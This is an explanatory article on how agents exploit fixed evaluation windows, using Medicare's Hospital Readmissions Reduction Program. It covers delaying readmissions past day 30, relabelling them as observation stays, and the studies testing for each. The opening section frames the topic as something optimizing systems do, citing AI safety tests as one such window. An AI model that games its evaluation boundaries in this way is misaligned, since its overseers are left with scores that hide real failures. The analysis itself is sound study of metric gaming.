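# Fixed evaluation windows and how optimizing systems exploit their boundaries

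## What is an evaluation window, and how can an agent exploit it?

An evaluation window is the time span and the categories of events within which outcomes count towards a measure of performance. Nearly every measure has one, since nobody can wait indefinitely for results or record every kind of event. A bank's default rate covers loans that fail within a set number of months, a university's graduation rate covers students who finish within a set number of years, and a safety test of an AI system covers what the system does before the test ends.

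The agent is the hospital, company, official or computer program whose results the measure tracks. When its reward depends on the score, it can raise the score by improving outcomes or by moving bad outcomes across a boundary, which is the point in time, or the line between categories, at which an outcome stops counting. Moving a bad outcome out of the window without preventing it is called displacement. Displacement is called delay when it moves the outcome past the last day that counts, and relabelling when it moves the outcome into a category that the measure leaves out.

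The richest evidence on how often agents do this comes from American hospitals. Medicare is the US federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Since October 2012, its Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program (HRRP) has cut payments to hospitals whose patients are readmitted too often within 30 days of discharge. The cutoff is sharp and public, and Medicare's billing records date inpatient stays, outpatient visits and emergency visits, so researchers can follow a patient who returns on day 31 as easily as one who returns on day 29.

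### The five parts of a window

A window has a starting event, a horizon, a list of counted categories, a performance period and a payoff rule. The designer chooses each one separately, and an agent can exploit each in a different way.

In the HRRP, the starting event that opens the 30-day window is a patient's discharge from an index stay, a hospital stay for one of the conditions the program covers. *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, a guide from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, lists six conditions today: heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, coronary bypass surgery, and planned hip or knee replacement. The patient must leave alive, and a stay that begins within 30 days of an earlier discharge for the same condition does not open a new window. The economist Atul Gupta reconstructed these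 rules from the government's program code. An appendix to his study of the penalty, *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2020), gives the example of a patient who leaves hospital after heart failure on September 20 and returns with pneumonia on October 5. The return is a readmission for the heart failure stay and also an index stay for pneumonia, with its own 30-day window.

The horizon is the length of time over which outcomes count after the starting event, here 30 days.

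Within those 30 days, only some events count. The HRRP covers unplanned admissions to the same hospital or to another acute care hospital, whatever the diagnosis, so a heart failure patient who comes back with a broken hip is a readmission like any other. CMS leaves out certain planned returns, which Gupta puts at under 5% of all readmissions. The larger gap in coverage lies in the word "admission". The federal regulation, in eCFR's *Adjustments to the Base Operating DRG Payment Amounts*, defines a readmission as an admission to a hospital within 30 days of discharge. A patient who spends six hours in the emergency department and goes home has not been an inpatient, and so is not a readmission. Nor is a patient on an observation stay, which is hospital care that the hospital bills as outpatient treatment even if the patient sleeps in a hospital bed. Observation stays had been growing for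 years, as Albritton, Belnap and Savitz note in *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (2017), and they do not count towards the penalty. A patient who dies at home on day 12 does not count either. (A separate Medicare program does reward hospitals for low death rates among patients with some of the same conditions.)

Medicare also counts only the first return after a stay. If a heart failure patient goes home on September 20, comes back on October 5 and comes back again on October 15, Medicare records one readmission for the September stay. The HRRP therefore measures the probability that a patient returns at least once, and further returns do not add to the hospital's penalty for the original stay.

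The performance period is the span of months or years whose cases count toward one score. It is distinct from the horizon, which is how long each case is followed. The HRRP follows each patient for 30 days and, for most of its history, pooled three years of patients. Pooling makes the score more stable, since a small hospital may see only a few dozen heart failure patients in a year. It also means that penalties come long after the care they are based on. Discharges from July 2012 to June 2015 determined the penalties for fiscal 2017, which began in October 2016.

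Finally, the payoff rule turns the score into a reward or a penalty. In the HRRP, this rule is a formula that determines how much a hospital gains by keeping one patient out of the readmission count.

### How Medicare turns readmissions into a penalty

For each condition CMS computes an excess readmission ratio: the hospital's risk-adjusted readmissions divided by the number that an average hospital would expect with the same patients. A ratio of 1.10 means 10% more readmissions than expected. Gupta writes the original penalty rate in a form equivalent to this:

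penalty rate = (1/B) × Σ max(0, r − 1) × b

The sum runs over the covered conditions. B is the hospital's total base payments from Medicare over the performance period, b is the part of those payments for patients with a given condition, and r is the excess readmission ratio for that condition. Base payments are Medicare's standard payments for inpatient stays, before extras such as those for training doctors.

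A hypothetical hospital receives $100 million in base payments over three years. Heart failure accounts for $4 million of that and has a ratio of 1.10, while pneumonia accounts for $3 million and has a ratio of 1.05. The hospital's other ratios are below 1. The excess is 0.10 × $4 million = $400,000 for heart failure and 0.05 × $3 million = $150,000 for pneumonia. The total of $550,000 is 0.55% of $100 million, so Medicare cuts every base payment to the hospital by 0.55% for a year, including payments for patients who have neither condition. If base payments that year are about a third of the $100 million, the hospital loses roughly $183,000.

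Because of the "max" in the formula, a hospital gets no credit for a ratio below 1, so it cannot offset a bad record on pneumonia with a good one on hip replacements. Gupta infers that managers will tend to leave strong departments alone and concentrate on weak ones.

The formula also makes a single readmission expensive. Suppose the $4 million for heart failure came from 500 stays at $8,000 each, with 100 expected readmissions and 110 actual ones. One fewer readmission would lower the ratio from 1.10 to 1.09 and the penalty rate by 0.04 percentage points, saving the hospital about $13,300 in one year. The three-year period moves forward one year at a time, so the same patient counts in three successive calculations, and the total saving is about $40,000. That is five times what Medicare paid for the original stay, because the multiple is one divided by the expected readmission rate of 20%.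 The actual saving is lower, because CMS uses a statistical model that pulls the ratios of smaller hospitals towards the average, and because the hospital also gives up its payment for the second stay. The penalty is still large enough to make displacement worth considering.

It does not apply to every hospital. Avoiding one more readmission saves nothing for a hospital well below the threshold, or for one so far above it that its penalty has reached the cap. The cap was 1% of base payments in fiscal 2013, 2% in 2014 and 3% from 2015 onwards. Few hospitals reach it (fewer than 5% in 2015, according to Gupta). A hospital between those extremes has to guess whether avoiding a readmission will save it money, because it will not know its final ratio, or the average it must beat, until long after the patient has gone home.

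The threshold of 1 lasted until fiscal 2018. Hospitals with many poor patients were much more likely to receive penalties despite the risk adjustment, and in 2016 Congress required CMS to compare like with like. CMS's *New Stratified Methodology Hospital-Level Impact File User Guide* (2017) lays out the method in force since fiscal 2019. CMS sorts hospitals into five peer groups by the share of their patients who qualify both for Medicare and for full benefits under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The median ratio in the peer group then replaces the 1 in the formula. Conditions with fewer than 25 eligible discharges drop out. The formula becomes:

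penalty rate = (N/B) × Σ max(0, r − m) × b, up to 3%

Here m is the peer-group median for the condition, and N is the neutrality modifier, which CMS sets so that Medicare saves the same total as under the old formula. If the invented hospital belongs to a group with medians of 1.02 for heart failure and 0.99 for pneumonia, and N is 0.95, its excess is (0.08 × $4 million + 0.06 × $3 million) × 0.95 = $475,000, and its penalty falls from 0.55% to 0.475%. (These medians and the modifier are also invented.) Karen Joynt Maddox, a physician at Washington University who led a study of the new method, projected in Healio's *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program led to shift in excess readmission penalties* (2019) that hospitals serving the poor would pay over $22 million less in 2019.

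A hospital pays a penalty if it is above the median on any of the six conditions, so more than half of hospitals can be penalized. HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System*, a summary of the rules by an association of hospital finance managers, reports CMS's estimate that 2,358 of 2,832 eligible hospitals, or 83%, will pay a penalty in fiscal 2027. The penalties average 0.48% of those hospitals' payments. Most eligible hospitals therefore have some reason to care about the 30-day count, though the penalty is usually well below the cap.

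CMS has changed parts of the window twice in the past two years. CMS's *FY 2026 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2025) announced the first changes, which took effect in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The six measures used to cover only patients whose hospital bills the government pays directly. They now also cover patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, and the performance period is two years instead of three. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) adds a seventh measure, readmissions after sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals will receive confidential reports on it for fiscal 2028 and 2029, and it will count towards penalties from fiscal 2030.

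| Part of the window | At the start, October 2012 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting event | Discharge after heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia | Discharge after any of six conditions; sepsis counts towards penalties from fiscal 2030 |
| Patients | Traditional Medicare | Traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage |
| Horizon | 30 days | 30 days |
| Counted category | Unplanned inpatient admission | Unplanned inpatient admission |
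| Performance period | Three years | Two years |
| Payoff rule | Threshold of 1; cap of 1% | Peer-group median; cap of 3% |

The two rows that matter most for displacement have not changed. The window still ends after 30 days, and emergency visits and observation stays still don't count. CMS has a broader measure, excess days in acute care, but uses it in a different program.

The new rules change what a readmission costs a hospital. After public comments, CMS decided to count Medicare Advantage patients in the ratios but leave them out of the payment amounts, B and b. At a hospital where these patients double the number of heart failure cases, one readmission moves the ratio half as far, while the payments at stake stay the same. The $40,000 in the example above becomes $20,000. This equally weakens the incentives to displace a patient and to prevent the readmission. Shortening the performance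 period doesn't change the total cost of a readmission, because each patient now enters two calculations with a weight of one half instead of three with a weight of one third.

For sepsis, the evaluation window for fiscal 2030 is already open. HFMA gives it as July 2026 to June 2028, so if a hospital discharges a sepsis patient in December 2026 and the patient returns, the hospital may pay for that return starting in October 2029.

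### What an agent can do about a window

Suppose a hospital expects a certain number of heart failure patients to return within 30 days and wants fewer of these returns on its record.

A hospital can make its patients healthier, and those who stay well are left out of this count and every other. Nurses can telephone after discharge, pharmacists can check new prescriptions for clashes with old ones, and doctors can see patients within a week. CMS had this response in mind and refers in its guide to better communication and coordination of care.

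A hospital can delay a patient's return. A doctor who sees a patient on day 29 might adjust the medication and ask the patient to come back on Monday. If Monday is day 32, the admission happens but Medicare does not count it.

A hospital can relabel a patient's return as an observation stay instead of an admission. For example, when a patient comes back on day 9, short of breath, the hospital keeps them under observation for a day and a half. The bed and the nurses may be the same as for an admission, but the hospital bills the stay differently.

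An agent can also choose which cases enter the window. A hospital that places frail patients under observation on their first visit, instead of admitting them, never starts the readmission window for them. Admitting more mild cases also lowers its readmission rate, because those patients are unlikely to return. Risk adjustment is meant to correct for such differences, but it relies only on what the hospital records, so a hospital can raise its expected readmissions by recording more illnesses per patient.

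None of this requires bad faith. Observation is the right treatment for some patients, and a doctor may have good reasons to wait until Monday. The payoff rule shifts decisions in doubtful cases. Since any one of those decisions could be medically justified, a single patient's chart will rarely prove displacement, and researchers look for it in totals across many patients.

An agent that cares only about its own costs will displace an event when the charge it saves exceeds the cost of moving the event. The cost of relabelling is roughly the same whenever the event occurs, but the cost of delay depends on how long the delay must be. If the horizon is 30 days, an event due on day d must be delayed by 31 − d days to fall outside it.

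This example uses invented numbers, much smaller than the HRRP's, to keep the arithmetic easy. Each counted event costs the agent $1,100. Holding an event back costs $200 a day, and relabelling it costs $500.

| Event due on day | Cost of delay to day 31 | Choice if only delay is possible | Choice if relabelling is possible too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,000 | Pay the charge | Relabel |
| 25 | $1,200 | Pay the charge | Relabel |
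| 26 | $1,000 | Delay | Relabel |
| 28 | $600 | Delay | Relabel |
| 29 | $400 | Delay | Delay |
| 30 | $200 | Delay | Delay |

Suppose one bad event falls due on each day of a 30-day window. If the agent can only delay events, it moves those due on days 26 to 30 past the end of the window and accepts the penalty for the rest, so the official count drops from 30 to 25. If it can also relabel events, it relabels those due on days 1 to 28 and delays only those due on days 29 and 30, where delaying takes less effort than relabelling. The official count then drops to zero. In both cases, 30 bad events still happen.

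The agent can therefore use delay only on events near the end of the window, but it can relabel events anywhere in it. Delay is worthwhile only within a certain distance of the end, equal to the charge divided by the daily cost of waiting. In this example that is 5.5 days, regardless of the horizon's length. If the designer stretched the horizon from 30 days to 90, the agent would still delay five days' worth of events, but these would be one in eighteen instead of one in six. A longer horizon does nothing to limit relabelling.

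An agent that can relabel events may also do so instead of making real improvements. Suppose the agent could prevent any of these events for $700. If delay is the only alternative, it prevents the events of days 1 to 27 and delays the last three, so the measure mostly works as intended. If the agent can relabel an event for $500, it prevents none of them.

Real agents face complications that the example leaves out. A hospital does not control when a patient falls ill, and turning away a patient with fluid on the lungs for five days could kill them, so each day of delay may do enormous harm. That would fit the finding that American hospitals barely delayed readmissions. The downside of relabelling also varies, but it depends more on the patient's condition than on the date. Observation may be enough for someone who needs a day of intravenous drugs, but not for someone who needs a week in intensive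 care. Patients also bear part of the cost. Albritton and colleagues point out that patients under observation pay 20% of the bill, and that the time does not count towards the three inpatient days they need before Medicare will cover a nursing facility. A hospital that considers only its own finances will ignore those costs.

### Three tests for displacement

Any of the four responses could lower the official count. To tell them apart, researchers have to look outside the window, and they mostly use three methods.

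The simplest check is to plot how many patients return on each day after discharge and look for a pile-up after the cutoff. The day-30 cutoff has no effect on illness, so without displacement the line should pass smoothly from day 29 to day 32. Delay lowers the counts just before the cutoff and raises them just after it. In the invented example with delay alone, days 26 to 30 have no events and day 31 has six, one of its own and five delayed from those earlier days.

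If a hospital relabels readmissions as observation stays, its daily count of readmissions is low up to day 30, then steps up to its usual level and stays there. There is no heap, because the relabelled events never turn up on a later day. The same step may appear without relabelling if nurses telephone patients for 30 days and then stop, since the calls may reduce true readmissions before the cutoff. Plotting observation stays by day can separate the two explanations. If the hospital is relabelling, observation stays should be high up to day 30 and lower afterward.

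Regression discontinuity puts a number on a jump of this kind. The idea is that patients who return on day 30 are hardly different from patients who return on day 31, yet only the earlier group can cost the hospital money. If hospitals treat the two groups differently, the penalty is the likely reason. Albritton and colleagues used the method to ask whether hospitals keep returning heart failure patients under observation for longer when an admission would count against them. They fitted an equation of this form:

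Y = a + τD + β₁(X − c) + β₂D(X − c) + ε

Y is the outcome, such as the length of an observation stay in hours. X is the number of days since discharge, and c is the cutoff, set at 30.5. D is 0 before the cutoff and 1 after it. The equation fits one straight line to the data before day 30.5, with slope β₁, and another to the data after it, with slope β₁ + β₂. The last term, ε, is the variation the lines don't explain. The quantity of interest is τ, the vertical gap between the two lines at the cutoff. If the line for observation stays reaches 25 hours at the cutoff from the left and 24 hours from the right, τ is −1, and the penalty has lengthened stays by about an hour for patients near the cutoff.

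The method assumes that nobody can choose which side of the cutoff a case falls on, and researchers can partly check this. If hospitals did push their easier patients from day 30 to day 31, the two groups would no longer be alike, and τ would mix the effect of the penalty with the effect of the sorting. The standard check is the pile-up test, because a heap of cases on one side means that someone has been sorting. Albritton and colleagues found no heap in their data and no jump in patients' average age at the cutoff.

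Relabelling can happen on any day of the window, but even a sound regression discontinuity compares only cases near the cutoff and doesn't measure what happens on day 5. Suppose a hospital opens an observation unit because of the HRRP and sends all its milder returning patients there, without checking how long ago each one went home. Observation stays go up on days 5, 30 and 31 alike, so there is no jump at the cutoff and τ is zero, even though the hospital has relabelled many readmissions. A null result at day 30 therefore rules out behavior that depends on the date, but not relabelling in general. Widening the band of days around the cutoff adds patients to the comparison but makes the groups less comparable, so researchers usually try several widths and distrust a result that appears in only one.

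Difference-in-differences can pick up a change across the whole window. It compares two groups over time, one that a policy affects and one that it does not. Suppose that readmissions after heart failure, which the HRRP covers, fall from 22% to 19%, while readmissions after some condition that it does not cover fall from 15% to 14%. The first group improved by three points. One of those points might have come anyway, from whatever was lowering readmissions everywhere, so the estimated effect of the program is a fall of two points:

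effect = (19 − 22) − (14 − 15) = −2

The calculation is valid only if, without the policy, the comparison group and the group covered by the policy would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe this, but researchers can check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the policy began. One of Gupta's comparison groups is patients with gastroenteritis, an inflammation of the stomach and gut that is unrelated to the conditions the HRRP first covered. These patients are treated in the same hospitals, so they also benefit if a hospital improves its discharge routine for everybody. The comparison then subtracts part of the program's effect and understates it.

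A difference-in-differences analysis of readmissions alone cannot distinguish a patient who stayed well from one who returned but whose stay the hospital recorded under another label, because neither is counted as a readmission. To find out what happened to the patients missing from the count, researchers have to run the same comparison on outcomes Medicare does not count: returns after day 30, observation stays, emergency visits and deaths.

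## Did hospitals delay readmissions past day 30?

Returns after day 30 are the easiest of these outcomes to check. Two groups of researchers searched Medicare's records for patients who came back just after the cutoff instead of just before it and found almost none. The simplest version of the boundary hypothesis, that an agent delays a bad outcome until it no longer counts, therefore does not hold in its best-known example.

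### Days 26–30 against days 31–35

*Observational study assessing changes in timing of readmissions around postdischarge day 30* (Nathan, Martinez and colleagues, 2020) compared readmissions in the last five days of the 30-day window with those in the five days after it. Readmissions become less frequent as time since discharge increases, so a difference between the two periods would not by itself show that hospitals were delaying them. The researchers therefore tested whether the difference changed after the penalties began, and whether it changed more for conditions covered by the HRRP than for others.

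The data cover patients in traditional Medicare who left hospital between January 2007 and October 2015. The period before the program runs to March 2009, and the penalty period starts in October 2012. The study treats the three and a half years in between as a separate implementation phase. Hospitals already had a reason to react during part of that phase, since the first penalties depended on earlier discharges. The study compares conditions within the same hospital and month, so a general shortage of beds, for example, would affect both sides of the comparison.

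Suppose that before the program a group of hospitals had 100 heart failure patients return on days 26–30 and 92 on days 31–35, a gap of −8. Under the penalties the counts are 96 and 94, a gap of −2. Over the same years the gap for other conditions goes from −8 to −6. The heart failure gap has moved by six and the other by two, which leaves four. Each delayed patient lowers the earlier count by one and raises the later count by one, so a difference of four means two delayed patients. (These numbers are invented, and the researchers used a regression model for counts instead of simple subtraction, but the logic is the same.)

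For heart attack, Nathan and colleagues found no significant change (p = 0.19, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five). They did find significant increases in later returns for three other conditions:

| Condition | Increase on days 31–35 relative to days 26–30 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.040% | 0.024% to 0.056% |
| Pneumonia | 0.022% | 0.002% to 0.042% |
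| Stroke | 0.035% | 0.010% to 0.060% |

These extra returns made up less than 0.01% of readmissions in the period. The dataset covers most older Americans for almost nine years, so even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Nathan and colleagues considered the shifts too small to matter clinically.

The pattern across conditions also fits poorly with the penalty as the cause. The HRRP has covered heart attack from the start and does not cover stroke. If hospitals were delaying patients' returns to avoid the penalty, returns should have shifted for heart attack and not for stroke. Instead, they shifted for stroke, by nearly as much as for heart failure, and not for heart attack.

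### The curve of returns through day 60

*Evaluation of 30-Day Hospital Readmission and Mortality Rates Using Regression-Discontinuity Framework* (Khera, Wang and colleagues, 2019) calculated a readmission rate for every day up to day 60, using discharges from 3,256 hospitals between July 2008 and June 2016. The table gives the rates at the median hospital and the daily average calculated from each.

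| Condition | Days 1–30 | Daily average | Days 31–60 | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 19.6% | 0.65% | 7.8% | 0.26% |
| Heart failure | 23.0% | 0.77% | 11.4% | 0.38% |
| Pneumonia | 17.5% | 0.58% | 8.3% | 0.28% |

The readmission rate in the second month was half that of the first or less because daily rates fell across most of the 60 days as patients recovered, not because of the cutoff. Khera and colleagues found no break in that decline at day 30 for any of the three conditions, using regression discontinuity with flexible curves instead of straight lines.

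They found no jump in deaths either. If hospitals had been turning away seriously ill patients in the last days of the window, some of those patients might have died around the cutoff.

Hospitals that had paid penalties also showed no jump in readmissions or deaths after day 30. This check is weaker than it looks, because a hospital that successfully delayed readmissions would be less likely to pay a penalty, and so less likely to be in this group. The full set of hospitals includes any that succeeded, and its curve is just as smooth.

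The study had a more than 95% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1% if one existed. If this means percentage points, it is about a quarter of the daily readmission rate for heart failure patients around day 30, which was roughly 0.4 points. If hospitals delayed one in eight of the readmissions due on day 30 until day 31, the rate would fall by 0.05 points on day 30 and rise by 0.05 on day 31, creating a jump of 0.1. The test could have missed a smaller shift.

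But such a shift would barely affect a hospital's score, because most readmissions happen early. *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility* (Alkayali, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied 617,841 discharges and found that most 30-day readmissions came within 14 days. For heart failure, about an eleventh of readmissions fall in the last five days of the window, compared with a sixth in the previous section's invented example. Delaying one in eight of these late heart failure readmissions past day 30 would lower the 30-day rate from 23.0% to about 22.75%, and delaying all of them would lower it only to about 21%.

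The study has two other limits. Just over half of its eight years came before the first penalties in October 2012, so pooling all eight would dilute any delay that began then. Nathan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the penalty years with the earlier ones. A national average can also hide a few unusual hospitals. If 100 average-sized hospitals out of the 3,256 delayed every heart failure readmission due on day 30 to day 31, the jump at those hospitals would be about 0.8 points, but the national jump would be only about 0.025. The American College of Cardiology's *Trends in Hospital Readmissions and Mortality Rates*, a summary of the study for heart specialists, concludes only that deferral past day 30 is "not widespread".

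### Who decides the day of return

Hospitals did not delay readmissions past day 30, even though they had a financial incentive to do so. At the hypothetical hospital in the previous section, one fewer heart failure readmission saved up to $40,000 in penalties. Preventing the readmission would lose the hospital the $8,000 it would have earned from the second stay, while delaying it until day 31 would avoid the penalty and still bring in the $8,000.

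Delay has one drawback for the hospital under the formula. A heart failure patient who returns with heart failure on day 31 instead of day 30 opens a new window, and a patient who has already come back once may well do so again. Suppose the chance of another return is one in two, while the risk adjustment puts it at one in five. The hospital then averages 109.5 readmissions against 100.2 expected, a ratio of 1.093. The ratio would have been 1.09 if the patient had stayed well and 1.10 if the patient had returned on day 30. The new window therefore removes a little over a quarter of the saving from delay, and the rest is still worth far more than the original stay.

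The hospital does not control when a patient returns. A patient with heart failure comes back when fluid has built up and breathing has become difficult, and the patient or a relative usually decides to call an ambulance. As Albritton and colleagues point out, patients are unlikely to wait for day 31 to spare the hospital a penalty. Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, add that returns after the first week depend mostly on how patients look after themselves and the care they get outside the hospital. Those returns make up about two-thirds of the 30-day readmissions that Medicare counts, including all those close enough to the cutoff to be worth delaying.

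To act ahead of time, a hospital would need to know who was about to return. Ziedan and Kaestner note that the usual methods for identifying preventable readmissions in advance are often inaccurate, and newer models have not solved the problem. Alkayali and colleagues predicted returns separately for days 0–7, 8–14, 15–21 and 22–30. Their models ranked patients by risk acceptably in each interval, but beyond day 7 the positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who actually return) was modest. To delay readmissions deliberately, a hospital would need a much finer forecast that could distinguish a return on day 29 from one on day 32.

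A hospital often learns that a patient is returning only when the patient arrives. To delay the readmission, it would then have to send home someone who seems to need a bed and hope that they come back after the cutoff. The patient could get worse or die, or go to another hospital, where an admission would still count against the first. The second hospital is paid for admitting the patient and has no reason to protect the first hospital's score. Albritton and colleagues left observation stays at other hospitals out of their analysis for a similar reason.

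Hospitals control the dates of some admissions, such as procedures booked weeks ahead. But the HRRP counts only unplanned readmissions, so many of the admissions that a hospital could most easily reschedule don't count toward its penalty. The records look different where a facility can arrange the date and its payment depends on that date. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Vulnerabilities in Medicare's Interrupted-Stay Policy for Long-Term Care Hospitals* (2014) identified 59 long-term care hospitals that took back unusually many patients just after a payment threshold.

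### Behavior that a day-30 test can miss

Khera and colleagues interpreted the smooth curve as a sign that hospitals had lowered the risk of readmission regardless of the date. Better discharge planning would have that effect, since a patient who understands their medication is less likely to return on day 10, day 30 or day 45.

If hospitals became less willing to readmit patients in general, the curve would be just as smooth. For example, if emergency doctors declined to admit one in ten of the returning patients they would once have admitted, regardless of the day, the official 30-day readmission rate for heart failure would fall from 23.0% to 20.7%, even though the patients would be no healthier.

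If doctors did look at the date and returned to their old habits on day 31, the heart failure curve would have a step of about 0.04 points at the cutoff. Khera and colleagues could easily have missed a step that small. Nathan and colleagues had a better chance of finding it, because this behavior would lower the count for days 26–30 without changing the count for days 31–35. They found only tiny shifts, so doctors were probably doing little of this.

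Hospitals may well have been reluctant to readmit patients regardless of how close they were to day 30. Gupta attributes only about half of hospitals' response to the penalty to better care, so something else must explain the rest. One possibility is relabelling, in which staff place a returning patient under observation instead of admitting them. Staff make this choice after the patient arrives, so the hospital doesn't need to predict or influence when the patient falls ill.

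## Did hospitals relabel returning patients?

Medicare's readmission rate fell between 2007 and 2015 while observation stays rose. Counting observation stays as readmissions removes about half of the apparent improvement, so relabelling lowered the official rate far more than delaying readmissions did. However, observation stays grew almost as fast among patients whose return could not lead to a penalty. Most of the shift therefore seems to have had causes other than the penalties, and payment audits are the most likely one.

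### What an observation stay is

Doctors originally used observation to watch a patient for some hours before deciding whether to admit them or send them home, almost entirely in separate units. *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program and Observation Hospitalizations* (Sheehy, Kaiksow and colleagues, 2021) describes how observation has since spread to ordinary wards and even intensive care. There, a doctor's order may be the only difference between an observation patient and the inpatient in the next bed. CMS says that patients who are likely to need hospital care across two or more midnights should generally be inpatients, yet many observation stays last that long. In 2012, 26% lasted two nights and another 11% lasted three or more (Himmelstein and Woolhandler, 2015, *Quality Improvement*).

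A patient under observation may notice no difference from an inpatient stay until the bill arrives. An inpatient pays no more than a fixed deductible, while an observation patient owes 20% of the bill. Albritton and colleagues report that observation stays of more than 24 hours cost significantly more than comparable inpatient stays. Time under observation also doesn't count toward the three inpatient days required for nursing-facility cover, so someone who spends two nights under observation and then two as an inpatient must pay for the facility or do without it.

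Observation and inpatient stays can look the same from the bedside, but the patients differ on average. *Evidence of Racial and Geographic Disparities* matched observation patients with similar short-stay inpatients and found that the observation patients were 3.4 percentage points less likely to be readmitted within 30 days and 1.9 points less likely to die. Doctors probably choose observation for people who are less ill in ways that billing records don't show. Some of the growth in observation may therefore be sensible treatment of milder cases, although a patient who comes back for observation has still returned to the hospital.

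### Readmissions fell while observation rose

*Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman, 2016) followed patients from 3,387 hospitals for 30 days after discharge. The study came from the US health department, which also runs Medicare. It compared the three conditions that the program covered from the start (heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia) with conditions outside the program.

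| Share of discharges followed within 30 days by | Oct 2007–Sept 2008 | June 2014–May 2015 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission, three original conditions | 21.5% | 17.8% | −3.7 |
| Observation, three original conditions | 2.6% | 4.7% | +2.1 |
| Readmission, other conditions | 15.3% | 13.1% | −2.2 |
| Observation, other conditions | 2.5% | 4.2% | +1.7 |

Zuckerman concluded that the rise in observation did not explain the fall in readmissions, partly because the timing did not match. Before Congress created the HRRP in March 2010, readmissions for the original conditions were falling by 0.017 percentage points a month. Over the next two and a half years, they fell by 0.103 points a month. The rise in observation sped up only slightly, from 0.020 points a month to 0.025.

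The other reason came from comparing hospitals. If relabelling caused the fall in readmissions, the hospitals with the largest rises in observation should have had the largest falls. The correlation was only −0.03 (p = 0.07), where −1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation.

This comparison doesn't rule out relabelling. It covers 2,936 hospitals that had patients with these conditions in both April 2010 and October 2012, and the average hospital discharged about 25 such patients a month. If the changes were measured between those two months, one patient would move an average hospital's observation rate by four percentage points, about twice the national rise over the whole study. The calculation gave larger hospitals more weight, which reduces the noise, but a little relabelling at many hospitals could still leave the correlation close to zero.

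David Himmelstein and Steffie Woolhandler, doctors who co-founded Physicians for a National Health Program (PNHP), which campaigns for single-payer health insurance, had already argued the opposite. Using government figures, they calculated that 36% of the fall in readmissions between 2010 and 2013 was a shift to observation. The most striking figures in PNHP's *Hospitals game Medicare readmission rules, avoiding fines but penalizing patients* (2015) are for heart attack. Readmissions fell by 1.8 points, but observation stays rose by 0.7 and emergency visits by 1.2, so urgent returns of all kinds rose by 0.1 points.

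Woolhandler, Himmelstein and colleagues answered Zuckerman in a 2016 letter, *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, which compared the 2.1-point rise in observation stays with the 3.7-point fall in readmissions. They also disputed Zuckerman's preferred explanation, that hospitals were unsure which admissions Medicare's auditors would accept. They wrote that such confusion was unlikely to have kept growing for years while hospitals gave up billions in payments.

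The rise in observation equals 57% of the fall in readmissions for the original conditions and 77% for the other conditions. Hospitals faced no HRRP penalty for patients with the other conditions, so the penalty is a poor explanation for most of the growth in observation. Both sides may be partly right, because Zuckerman asked whether the program had caused a shift to observation, while Himmelstein and Woolhandler mainly asked whether fewer patients were really coming back.

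### Counting every kind of return

In *Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge for medical conditions* (2019), Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues measured total returns by adding up readmissions, observation stays and emergency visits from which the patient went home. They studied about three million discharges for the three original conditions between January 2012 and September 2015, and counted every return within 30 days instead of only the first.

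| Type of return | Monthly change per 100 discharges | Approximate change over 45 months |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | −0.023 | −1 |
| Observation stay | +0.022 | +1 |
| Emergency visit, then home | +0.023 | +1 |
| All returns | +0.023 | +1 |

The official measure improved while patients came back slightly more often. Wadhera and colleagues suggest that hospitals were working harder to treat returning patients without admitting them. That can explain at most half of the extra visits, because uncounted visits rose by about two per 100 discharges while readmissions fell by only one. The rest must have another source, perhaps patients who would once have seen their own doctor or stayed at home. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the penalty's effect from changes happening everywhere.

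Observation stays grew by 0.029 a month per 100 discharges among non-white patients, compared with 0.021 among white patients. The extra bills therefore fell more heavily on non-white patients.

Wadhera and colleagues got a different result from Zuckerman mainly because they studied a later period. Zuckerman's combined rate of readmissions and observation stays fell between April 2010 and September 2012 and then edged upward. Wadhera and colleagues began counting in January 2012, when most of the fall was over. They also included emergency visits, which Zuckerman did not.

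More recently, Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, examined 11,633 returns in a single Milwaukee hospital network between 2015 and 2023. They found that 7.5% were observation stays and 19.8% were emergency visits, compared with 7.9% and 28.5% in the national data of Wadhera and colleagues. One network cannot represent the country, but these figures do not suggest that observation stays kept growing as a share of returns.

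### First stays that never open a window

Studies that look only at returns after an admission miss patients whose first stay was under observation. Sheehy and colleagues included these patients, using all traditional Medicare records for most of 2014. Of the 3.8 million hospital stays for heart failure, heart attack, pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, 11% were observation stays. The HRRP's method missed 18% of the returns that followed (155,553 of 876,033).

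The study also broke down the 188,430 cases in which the first stay, the return or both were observation stays. (This is more than the number of missed returns, presumably because some patients also had a readmission that counted.) Only the return was an observation stay in 53% of these cases, only the first stay in 34%, and both in 13%. Nearly half of the cases therefore began with an observation stay, which does not start an evaluation window.

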